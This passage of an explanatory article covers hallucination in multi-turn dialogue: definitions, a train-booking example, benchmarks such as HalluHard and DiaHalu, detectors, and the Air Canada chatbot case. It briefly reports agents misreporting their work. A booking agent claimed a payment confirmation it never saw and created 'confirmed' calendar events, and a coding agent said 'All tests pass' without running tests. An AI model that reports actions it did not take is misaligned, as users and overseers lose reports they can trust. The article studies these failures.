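# Hallucination in multi-turn dialogue and its reduction through structured task flows

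## What counts as unsupported content in a conversation?

A conversational AI system hallucinates when it states a fact, records a value or reports an action that the available evidence does not support. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a treaty hallucinates, and so does a support agent that confirms a refund nobody has issued. "Invention" and "unsupported content" mean the same thing. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to computer vision, where it first had a positive meaning because software "hallucinated" missing detail into a blurred or damaged picture. Researchers working on generated text later used it for output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

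Current models still hallucinate. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark, tests a dozen models in small artificial worlds, such as chess positions and computer terminals, with questions about what they have observed. The leading models made almost no mistakes about information directly in front of them, but they did make mistakes about things they had observed earlier and about what would follow from an action.

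### Turns, slots and tool calls

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. In a conversation, that earlier text includes the dialogue history, which is everything the user and the system said before the current turn (one party's contribution). The model processes this history again each time it replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its developer interface as "stateless", meaning that the developer's software sends the whole conversation with every request. OpenAI's *conversation state* guide describes the same arrangement. Anthropic is also testing an option to store the conversation on its servers between requests.

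According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can write the earlier assistant turns, so they need not have come from Claude. The model therefore processes its own past replies like any other text, and a guess from two turns ago can look exactly like a fact it retrieved.

Ji and colleagues divide dialogue systems by purpose. A task-oriented system helps the user complete a specific task, such as booking a restaurant, while an open-domain system keeps up a long, engaging conversation. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the classic task-oriented design, which dates back to GUS, a 1970s travel-planning program. The designer defines named fields, called slots, for the information the system needs, such as origin city, destination city and departure date. In the simplest version, the system asks questions until it has filled the slots, queries a database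 and reports the results.

The system keeps a dialogue state, a record of the slot values from the whole conversation so far. If a user asks for a cheaper restaurant and then for Thai food downtown, the state after the second turn holds the price, food and area. In systems that take actions, the state also needs to record which steps are complete.

To look up a timetable or reserve a seat, a language model has to make a tool call, which is a request to outside software. *Duopra* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant, gives an example from the assistant's training data. A user asks whether flight CA1701 will be late tomorrow. The model says "Let me check" and sends the flight number and date to a flight-status tool. It waits for the result before telling the user that the flight is twenty minutes late. The answer depends on this call, which the user never sees.

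### A train booking with four inventions

Suppose a user asks an agent for a train from Oxford to London on Friday for two people. The agent has search and booking tools but uses neither. Its reply contains seven claims: "You're booked: Oxford to London on Friday, two people, the 09:15, railcard applied, reference TX41."

| Claim | Evidence available before the reply | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The route is Oxford to London | The user's request | Yes |
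| The day is Friday | The user's request | Yes |
| There are two passengers | The user's request | Yes |
| The booking exists | None: the agent made no booking call | No |
| The train is the 09:15 | None: the user gave no time and the agent ran no search | No |
| A railcard discount applies | None: the user mentioned no railcard and no tool priced a fare | No |
| The reference is TX41 | None: no booking system returned a reference | No |

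The user already knew the three supported claims but needed the agent for the other four, and cannot check those four from the conversation. The supported claims probably also make the reply more convincing, because they show that the agent understood the request.

A faithful dialogue state at this point would hold the route, the day and the number of passengers. It would leave the departure time blank and list no completed booking. If the system also wrote 09:15 into its time slot, both its reply and its dialogue state would contain invented content.

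*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents tested jointly by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes. One agent, asked to book flights through a web browser, clicked the Pay button and said it could see a message confirming payment. The tool output contained no such message, and the browser still showed the payment form. After another click, the agent said it could see the reservation details, again without looking at the page. It then created two Google Calendar events with a reservation number and a "confirmed" status, and told the user that the booking was done. This case comes from a qualitative review of individual runs, so it shows that agents do this but not how often.

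Coding agents make similar claims about finished work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with the logs of the same sessions. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", although it had only run text searches over the test files. The paper notes that an agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described, but the claim is still unsupported because the log contains no test run.

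### Contradicting the evidence and going beyond it

Ji and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In dialogue, the source is the dialogue history, any outside knowledge the system receives, or both.

One example for task-oriented dialogue starts from a structured instruction to tell the user about the Pickwick Hotel, with its price range given as moderate. A reply that puts the hotel in a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination. A reply that places it in San Diego is an extrinsic hallucination, even if the hotel is really there, because the instruction contains no location.

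In the train example, a reply giving the day as Saturday would be intrinsic, since the user asked for Friday. The 09:15 is extrinsic. The claim "You're booked" is harder to classify. It can't be verified from the chat alone, but the complete log of tool calls contradicts it, because the agent never called the booking system.

A definition from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, makes this precise. Let σ be the set of all situations that could have produced what the agent observed, and let φ be the set of situations in which a claim is true. There are three possibilities:

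- If σ ⊆ φ, the claim holds in every situation still possible, and the evidence shows it to be true.
- If σ ∩ φ = ∅, the claim holds in none of them, and the evidence shows it to be false.
- Otherwise the evidence leaves the claim open.

When an agent can read its own log, the log is part of its evidence. If the log shows no booking call, and that call is the only way to book, the evidence contradicts the agent's claim to have made a booking. The evidence does not settle whether there is a 09:15 train to London. Hallucination, as defined at the start, covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it leaves open.

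Other authors use these words differently. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's *training data*, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses a similar definition. This definition suits questions about general knowledge but fits bookings poorly, because no training data could contain a reservation that the user requested a minute ago. Ji and colleagues' definition works better for tasks. Because these definitions differ, two papers that both report "extrinsic hallucinations" may have counted different things.

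*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether they conflict with the user's input, the model's own earlier output, or established facts about the world. Conflict with earlier output matters particularly in long conversations. If the train agent says 09:15 in one turn and 10:15 in the next, the user can tell that something is wrong without seeing a timetable. Consistency proves little, however, because repeating 09:15 in every turn gives the agent no more evidence for it.

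### Faithfulness and truth

Researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is support from the available material, from factuality, which is truth about the world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a faithfulness hallucination as any output inconsistent with the source, even if it is true, and a factuality hallucination as any false claim, whatever the source contains.

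A response can be factually correct even if it is unfaithful to its source, and the reverse is also possible. *The Map of Misbelief* gives the example of a model that receives a text dating Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. If a timetable tool returned a 09:15 train that the operator had withdrawn the day before, an agent that passed this on would be faithful but wrong, and the timetable would need correcting.

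Which property matters depends on the task. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* with a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summaries might call this a hallucination, while those who study factual questions might not. Liu and colleagues argue that any such judgment depends on three choices that evaluators often leave unstated: what counts as true (the "reference world"), which part of that world the model can observe, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

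A sensible reference world for the train agent would be the timetable, the booking database and the log of tool calls. The agent can observe the conversation and whatever its tools return. The database should take precedence over anything either party has said about the status of a booking.

Liu and colleagues' definition is narrower than the one used for the table above. They count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false in the reference world, and they mark claims that nobody can evaluate as unknown. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the standard clear, though they concede that some of it is harmless or useful. The narrower rule makes sense for open questions, where much of what people say has no reference to check against. The broader rule makes more sense for bookings, because an agent that makes a definite but unsupported claim could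 have run a search or asked a question instead.

The choice of rule changes the count. Under the narrow rule, the booking, the discount and the reference are all false because no reservation exists. Whether the claim about the 09:15 is false depends on how the evaluator phrases it, since "you have seats on the 09:15" is false but "there is a 09:15 on Friday" might be true. Researchers who report a share of unsupported claims have to settle such questions before they start counting.

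### True facts and reasonable inferences

Suppose the agent guessed that a 09:15 train runs from Oxford to London on Fridays, and was right. The claim is still extrinsic, because nothing the agent had observed supported it. Ji and colleagues accept that extra facts of this kind can help by adding background that makes a text more informative. That is reasonable for a remark that London has several main stations, but less so for a departure time, which changes and which the user will act on.

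*SALMONN-duo* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing a voice agent, makes a similar distinction in its instructions for a language model that audits customer-support conversations for fabricated facts. The auditor may accept four kinds of evidence for a claim: what the user has said, the results of successful tool calls, the text of the company's policy, and simple arithmetic or paraphrase based on these. It may not use outside knowledge. Policy text can support a general rule or a standard price, but not a claim about a particular customer's account or the current state of a system.

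Under these instructions, evidence must also come before the claim it supports, and a later correction does not erase an error. If the train agent noticed its mistake and made a real booking in the next turn, its first reply would still be unsupported. The agent's earlier statements do not count as evidence for its later ones.

Yu and colleagues count what users say as support for facts about themselves, but it does not prove that an outside system has verified anything. If the user had mentioned owning a railcard, the agent could fairly have repeated that. "Railcard applied" would still have been unsupported, because a railcard is applied to a fare, and no fare existed.

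Some inference is unavoidable and acceptable. In the *Duopra* example, the user says "tomorrow" and the model sends the tool the date November 6, 2026, which follows from the date of the session. Multiplying a ticket price by two for two passengers is equally safe. The difficult inferences look just as natural but rest on incomplete evidence.

Zhao and colleagues tested one of these. They asked agents to act on a record that the user had described, for example by cancelling the flight reservation for a Sophia Silva, and varied what the search tool returned. When two reservations matched but the tool returned only the first, 36 older models went ahead in 79% of runs, compared with 80% when only one reservation existed. The newest Claude and GPT models went ahead in at least 93%. Examining the search result more closely would hardly have helped the agents, since a single result could mean either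 one match or two.

In a more telling condition, the search returned one reservation along with a count of two. The count meant that more than one reservation fit, yet the older models still acted in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when the tool listed both reservations. The newest models never acted in either condition. The experiment measured actions, not statements, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that tells a user "I found your reservation". Whether the search result supports that statement depends on how the search works, which the agent may not know.

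### Small talk

Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate very little hallucination in summaries and in text generated from data tables, where the reader wants only the contents of the source. Researchers tolerate more in dialogue because a conversation has to engage the user as well as be faithful, and a reply that merely repeated the dialogue history would be a bad one. In open conversation, the system also often has no connection to an outside source, so its statements are almost impossible to check. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) also says that additions may be acceptable or even required in open dialogue, provided they introduce no false facts.

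In an example from Ji and colleagues, a system chatting about tennis is given a sentence that names four leading players. The reply "I like Roger Nadal the most!" is an intrinsic hallucination because it merges two of the names. The reply "I like Djokovic", followed by a remark about his ranking, is an extrinsic one because the sentence contains no rankings. Most people chatting about tennis would correct the first reply but would not object to the second.

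This latitude applies less to task-oriented dialogue, because the argument for it rests on engagement, which doesn't matter for details like a reference number. Booking agents still make small talk, though, and a remark like "Friday is a nice day for a trip" needs no source. Yu and colleagues tell their auditor to ignore harmless filler, minor imprecision, and language that is clearly uncertain. "Let me check" counts as filler, but "I've checked" reports an action and needs a tool call behind it. They check for breaches of company procedure separately from this audit.

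### Services and policies that do not exist

Suppose the train agent offers to text the user the platform number on Friday morning but has no tool for sending texts. Yu and colleagues' instructions conflict on whether this counts as a failure. They list invented capabilities among the failures, but they exempt proposals and tell the auditor to give the agent the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases.

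Unsupported content may include false presuppositions. Zhao and colleagues borrow this term from linguistics, where a presupposition is something an utterance takes for granted without stating it. A request to cancel "the reservation" presupposes that there is exactly one. An offer to send a text presupposes that the agent can send texts, which an evaluator can check against the list of tools. If the agent has no such tool, the offer should count as unsupported, because the user may stop looking for the platform number and wait for the message.

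An invented policy can do more damage. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after the death of a grandmother. According to the chatbot, customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out claims after travel. Measured against that page, the answer was an intrinsic hallucination. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, so a language model may have generated the rule or an employee may have written it into a script.

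Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

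## How is the share of unsupported claims measured in open conversation?

User ratings are easy to collect, but they measure hallucination badly, because users often can't check what a chatbot tells them and its style affects how much they trust it. Jake Moffatt bought two flights after believing a false answer from Air Canada's chatbot, and he would probably have rated that answer highly if the airline had asked him that day. *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a research news page from Radboud University, reports that users rate an eloquent chatbot that gives wrong information as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously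 wrong".

A rating also covers a whole reply, so a single score for the train agent's reply would not separate its supported claims from its invented ones.

### Counting claims

Researchers therefore usually check a reply claim by claim. An evaluator, either a person or a language model acting as a judge, splits the reply into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check one at a time. The evaluator looks for evidence on each claim, decides whether the evidence supports it, and then divides:

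claim precision = supported claims ÷ checkable claims

hallucination rate = 1 − claim precision

The train reply contains seven checkable claims, and the evidence supports three. Its claim precision is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%, and its hallucination rate is 57%.

The result depends partly on how the evaluator splits the reply into claims. An evaluator who treats "you're booked on the 09:15" as one claim will count six claims, three of them supported, and the hallucination rate falls to 50% for the same reply. This has little effect on comparisons between models if one evaluator splits all their replies in the same way, but it can distort comparisons between studies.

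*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) calls extracting claims and checking each one the standard way to evaluate open-ended answers, citing FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024). SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, was released with LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers. It first extracts claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, a language model writes a Google query and uses the results to write the next one. After five rounds, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

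SAFE works well for facts that appear in an encyclopedia, but it receives only snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows for each page. It may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote deep inside a paper and no snippet includes it. It may also accept a false claim because a snippet uses similar words.

### Precision and saying less

A model can raise its claim precision by saying very little. Suppose the train agent had replied only "You'd like to travel from Oxford to London on Friday." Both claims would be supported, so the reply's precision would be 100%, but the user would have learned nothing new.

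One remedy is to report recall alongside the share of unsupported claims, since neither is enough by itself. Recall is the share of the facts a good answer needs that the reply correctly supplies. If a good answer here needs five facts (the route, the day, the number of passengers, a departure time and a price), the short reply supplies two, so its recall is 40%. The original reply supplies three, so its recall is 60%, even though it also contains invented claims.

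Measuring recall requires a list of the facts an answer should contain. Some benchmarks, such as KnowMT-Bench, have one for multi-turn answers, but open conversation usually doesn't. Fan and colleagues instead take a random sample of five claims from each reply, so that a long reply counts no more than a short one. This makes models easier to compare, but five safe, general claims will still score better than five detailed ones that are harder to get right.

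### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built their benchmark, HalluHard, because models already scored close to the maximum on older ones. With web search, GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that itself has an estimated error rate of about 3%. On LongFact, GPT-5 models had hallucination rates of around 1% even without search, because its questions are about topics that many websites cover.

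HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assault. The model has to say whether a court should admit testimony that, on the night before the crime, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published by 2023, so that the tested models could have been trained on them. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations, and the other half have between 5 and 30.

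The tested model gives three replies in each conversation. After the first and second replies, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim, which gives the judge something to look up. For law, research and medicine, the judging then runs in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims that come with a citation.
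2. For each claim, a planning model searches the web up to five times, taking five results each time, and stops early if it has enough evidence.
3. The software downloads promising web pages and PDFs in full and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge model decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If the evidence is not enough to decide, a model that can run its own web searches takes over.

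A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test. In one of the paper's examples, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described SimpleQA as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the SimpleQA paper, its reference answers should not change over time.

The standard is strict. In the instructions for legal claims, a reference fails if its year or page number is wrong, and a source that supports only part of a claim does not count as support. However, the first step misses false statements for which the model cites nothing, so they are not counted.

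Coding replies rarely cite sources, so Fan and colleagues have a judge with web search check each whole reply for installation commands, packages and functions that do not exist, such as a `read_jsonl` function in the data-analysis library pandas. One such error is enough to fail the reply. The coding figure is therefore the share of faulty *replies*, while the other three are shares of faulty claims.

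To test the claim-based judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, which took them about ten hours. The table compares each automatic judge with the students' agreed answers.

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the reference is real | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
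| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge did best on the harder question, at about a third of the OpenAI model's cost. But the test covered only 120 claims from one of the four domains, and the judge led SAFE by about seven claims and the OpenAI model by about four. The judge and the students disagreed on about 12% of content decisions, so the measured rate of content failures would be off by at most about 12 points, if every disagreement went in the same direction. An error of that size is large when comparing two models with close scores, but it is much smaller than most of the differences that web search made.

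### How often the models hallucinated

Fan and colleagues tested models that came out between August and December 2025. To limit costs they used 100 questions from each of the first three domains and all 200 coding questions. These are some of the hallucination rates:

| Model | Average | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
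| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

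Web search halved the average share of unsupported claims for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.2-thinking. But GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with search on legal questions, as did Claude Opus 4.5 on coding.

The averages combine faulty claims with faulty coding replies, so they have no simple interpretation. In the three domains scored by claim, the mean rate of faulty claims falls from 71.5% without search to 30.6% with it for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

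These figures describe models from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 had an average hallucination rate of 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. The figures also depend heavily on the questions. The original GPT-5 models hallucinated in 65% to 85% of cases on HalluHard, while the rate for the same family was about 1% on LongFact. The HalluHard figure comes from conversations in which users asked for precise citations on obscure subjects, and most conversations are easier than that.

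A model can also lower its rate by making fewer claims, so it helps to know how many claims each rate covers. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning had a hallucination rate of 46.4% over 1,267 claims. At its highest reasoning setting, the rate was 25.7% over 1,477 claims and the model cited more distinct sources, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 made more claims (1,454 instead of 1,184) at almost the same rate.

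High rates might mean that models often invent things, or only that the questions ask for details few people could supply. Fan and colleagues examined this with 350 short questions, some about obscure facts and others about things that do not exist. One question asked for the dimensions of a little-known painting by Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represents a fictitious work by "Aisha K. Belmonte". The models declined to answer more often when asked about fictitious works and papers, and gave wrong answers more often when asked about obscure real ones. A test that used only invented names would therefore make models look more careful than they are.

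### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reader who wants to check a chatbot's answer will often look up the citation, find that the source exists, and stop there. HalluHard's separate decisions on references and content show how much this would miss. On research questions, the failure rates were:

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
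| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

Subtracting the first column from the last gives the share of claims that cite a real source for something the source does not support. For GPT-5.2-thinking this share was 47% without search and 46% with it, although search removed most of the model's false references. For Claude Opus 4.5, search lowered the share from 45% to 23%.

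Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model might find a paper without being able to read it. The two models also searched differently, with Claude citing more encyclopedic pages and GPT more often finding research papers. If this explains the gap, part of Claude's advantage comes from choosing sources it could read, which is sensible but doesn't show that it reports difficult papers more faithfully.

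Among the claims these models made with web search, misreported real sources were several times as common as false references. False references are better known, probably because they are easy to expose.

### Later turns

Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models' own earlier mistakes, which stay in the dialogue history and affect the next reply. As evidence, they counted how many false references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared in later turns. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or about 20%, the highest share among the seven models checked. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 and DeepSeek-Reasoner 16 of 433, both about 4%.

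Some false references carry over, but for every model about 80% or more of them never came back. The rise may also be due to changes in the questions. In the legal conversations, the simulated user was instructed to make each follow-up "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". More specific questions call for more specific citations, which are easier to get wrong. Since later questions differed from earlier ones, the per-turn rates cannot separate the effect of a longer history from that of a harder question.

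In the coding conversations, the hallucination rate fell over the three turns, which suggests that the type of question matters a good deal. These conversations tended to begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which left less room for invention. The fall is evidence against the idea that a longer history always makes models less reliable, although the narrower questions may have more than offset such an effect.

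### Which evidence should count?

HalluHard checks claims against published sources. Other benchmarks give the model a text and check whether its answer stays within that text. Fan and colleagues object that this second kind of test partly measures whether a model follows instructions. In the earlier example, a model correctly answered that Google was founded in 1998, although its text gave the year as 2001. If the instructions were to use only the text, a benchmark that counts this answer as a hallucination penalizes the model for not following them, even though the model made nothing up.

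This objection is fair when the aim is to measure how prone a model is to inventing facts about the world, but it is weaker for conversations like the train booking. Only the dialogue history and the tool results, not the web, can show whether this user asked for Friday or whether the booking system returned a reference. A judge that ignores them cannot check the claims that matter most.

Many chatbots also answer from documents that their operator supplies. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. This is meant to reduce hallucination, but Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the documents. Their leaderboard at the company Vectara has tracked these errors since 2023, using a model trained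 to detect hallucinations. If an airline's chatbot misstates the refund policy, the customer is misled whether the model disregarded the policy or lacked the information.

The objection also applies in part to HalluHard. Its models had to follow detailed instructions about citing sources, and a correct legal claim with a mistyped year counts as a hallucination. In the coding domain, Fan and colleagues gave their judge the whole reply because a function that appears nowhere on the web may be defined a few lines earlier. Deciding what is supported therefore sometimes depends on context even in their own benchmark.

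A model's low hallucination rate on medical guidelines, checked against published sources, is a poor predictor of how often it will invent the details of a booking.

### Faulty conversations and the detectors that look for them

An operator with thousands of conversations a day can't check every claim by hand and may want software that flags suspicious ones. The precision and recall of such a detector are separate from claim precision, which describes the chatbot.

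Suppose the train agent sends 100 replies and 10 of them contain an invented claim. A detector flags 8 replies, of which 6 are faulty. Its precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. It has wrongly flagged two sound replies and let four faulty ones reach the user. A perfect detector would score 100% on both measures even if the agent invented something in every reply.

*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) is an early test for hallucination detectors that work on whole conversations. The researchers had pairs of models, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, talk to each other for six to ten rounds in four domains: knowledge questions, tasks such as bookings, small talk, and mathematical reasoning. In the first two domains, one model played the user, and the researchers corrected its lines where they did not sound human. Specialists in linguistics and language technology then labeled all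 1,103 dialogues. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was high (Fleiss's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The labels cover five types of error:

- **Non-factual** content conflicts with facts about the world.
- **Incoherence** is a conflict with the user's input, the context or the model's own words.
- **Irrelevance** is content unrelated to the topic.
- **Overreliance** means trusting the context too much, and so answering a question that has no answer.
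- **Reasoning errors** are mistakes in the mathematical conversations.

This definition of hallucination is broader than HalluHard's. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors such as 1 + 1 = 3, because these come from bad reasoning and not from inventing a fact. Irrelevance doesn't fit the definition of unsupported content well either, since an off-topic remark can be true. Incoherence and overreliance do fit, but they are the types a web search is most likely to miss, because a reply that changes the user's Friday to Saturday, for example, contradicts the user but no published source.

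Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a detector. Its results were:

| Domain | Dialogues | Share with a hallucination | GPT-4's precision | GPT-4's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 371 | 46% | 81% | 32% |
| Tasks | 210 | 36% | 74% | 31% |
| Small talk | 263 | 38% | 68% | 21% |
| Reasoning | 259 | 50% | 74% | 62% |
| All | 1,103 | 43% | 75% | 38% |

The overall figure of 43% is the share of dialogues with at least one error, so it is not comparable with HalluHard's rates. The dialogues average about seven rounds. If errors were independent, an error chance of about 8% in each round would be enough to produce that share.

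When GPT-4 flagged a dialogue as faulty, it was usually right, but it missed most of the faulty dialogues. The percentages correspond to 238 flagged dialogues, of which 179 were faulty, and 297 faulty dialogues that it missed. Asking it to reason step by step raised its recall on task dialogues from 31% to 40%, and giving it retrieved information raised its recall on knowledge dialogues from 32% to 43%. Chen and colleagues report no retrieval results for tasks or small talk, where outside information would often add little.

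These are old models, and current ones would presumably do much better, but the labeled dialogues are still in use. Rathore, Aneesh and Singh (2026), in *Temporal Graph Network*, used them to train and test a small detector designed for conversations. It represents a dialogue as a graph in which each turn is a point, starting with a list of numbers that summarizes the turn's meaning. Links join consecutive turns, and also any two turns that mention the same person, place or thing, however far apart they are. The detector then updates each turn's summary using information from the turns linked to it. Finally, it combines all the summaries, giving some more weight than others, and assigns the dialogue to one of the five error types or to "factual".

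In principle this suits contradictions across turns, since a link would connect two distant mentions of the same train. Rathore and colleagues compared several versions with an existing graph-based detector called GCA. They report accuracy, the share of dialogues put on the correct side of the line between faulty and sound, and F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

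| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GCA | 43.4% | 60.3% |
| Graph with both kinds of link | 61.3% | 53.1% |
| Graph with only shared-mention links | 62.2% | 58.4% |

The new detector has higher accuracy but a lower F1. Both comparisons are less impressive when set against detectors that simply flag every dialogue or none. In the full set, 43.2% of dialogues are faulty, so flagging every one would give an accuracy of 43.2% and an F1 of 60.3%. These are almost exactly GCA's scores, which suggests that GCA flagged nearly everything. Flagging nothing would give an accuracy of about 57%, only four or five points below the new detector. Because a detector can get a high F1 by flagging everything when faults are common, and high accuracy by flagging nothing when they are rare, readers need precision and recall separately to know what it does.

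The results by error type are weaker still. The version with both kinds of link had an F1 of 0.66 on reasoning errors, 0.33 on non-factual content, 0.16 on overreliance, 0.02 on incoherence and zero on irrelevance. The links between turns should have helped the detector find incoherence, but it had very few examples of the last two error types to learn from. Rathore and colleagues add that such errors may need a deeper understanding than their summaries of each turn can provide.

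In one dialogue, a user asks about Chen Li, a fictional Harvard professor, and the other speaker calls him a renowned bioengineer and describes his contributions to biomaterials. The detector classified the dialogue as factual, even though it gave the most weight to the turns that introduced the professor and his supposed achievements. Nothing in the conversation contradicts the invented career, so a detector that only compares the turns with one another has little basis for finding the error. It would need outside evidence that the professor does not exist.

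## Why does a model fill gaps with invented details?

In the train reply, the model invented a departure time, a railcard and a booking reference that nobody had supplied. It may have learned to do this from conversations in which people made things up. Its training and testing may have rewarded guesses, or it may have answered before the user had given all the necessary details.

### Training conversations with unsupported replies

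In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked three collections of conversations then commonly used to train chatbots: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Paid online workers had written the conversations, using short texts about the topic as sources. Two linguists labeled 200 randomly chosen replies from each collection. They counted a reply as fully or partly hallucinated if the source text did not support everything in it, even if it was true.

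Dziri and colleagues then trained three models on each collection, and the same linguists labeled 200 replies from each model. GPT-2 was an early OpenAI language model. DoHA processed the source text and the dialogue history separately. CTRL was a version of GPT-2 with added signals that steered it toward objective, supported statements. These are the shares of replies with unsupported content:

| Source of the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
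|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Four crowd workers also labeled a larger sample of 4,000 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found unsupported content in 74.4%.

GPT-2's rates were 15 to 19 points higher than those of the people it learned from, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. Some of the other differences may be due to chance, since gaps under about 9 points aren't reliable with 200 replies per figure. CTRL did much better than people on Wizard of Wikipedia, but another 42% of its replies there were uncooperative, though supported. Most of these copied large parts of the source text without responding to the other speaker.

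The human rates are less alarming than they look because more than half of the hallucinations in each collection were opinions, feelings or personal experiences, which are mostly harmless in small talk. The source texts in Wizard of Wikipedia also averaged only 27 words, so workers soon had to go beyond them to say anything interesting.

*FaithDial* (2022) gives better evidence that training conversations matter, because it tested the effect of changing them. It edited the 79.1% of replies in Wizard of Wikipedia that were hallucinated or uncooperative, then trained models on the result. The models became much more faithful to their source texts, including on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, two datasets it had not edited.

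Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They used small models trained to imitate one collection of conversations, whereas current assistants learn from far more varied text and go through several stages of training. Later work suggests that clean training data would not be enough to stop models from inventing details.

### Errors from clean data

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would produce false statements even if its training text contained none. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. It compares producing true statements with recognizing them:

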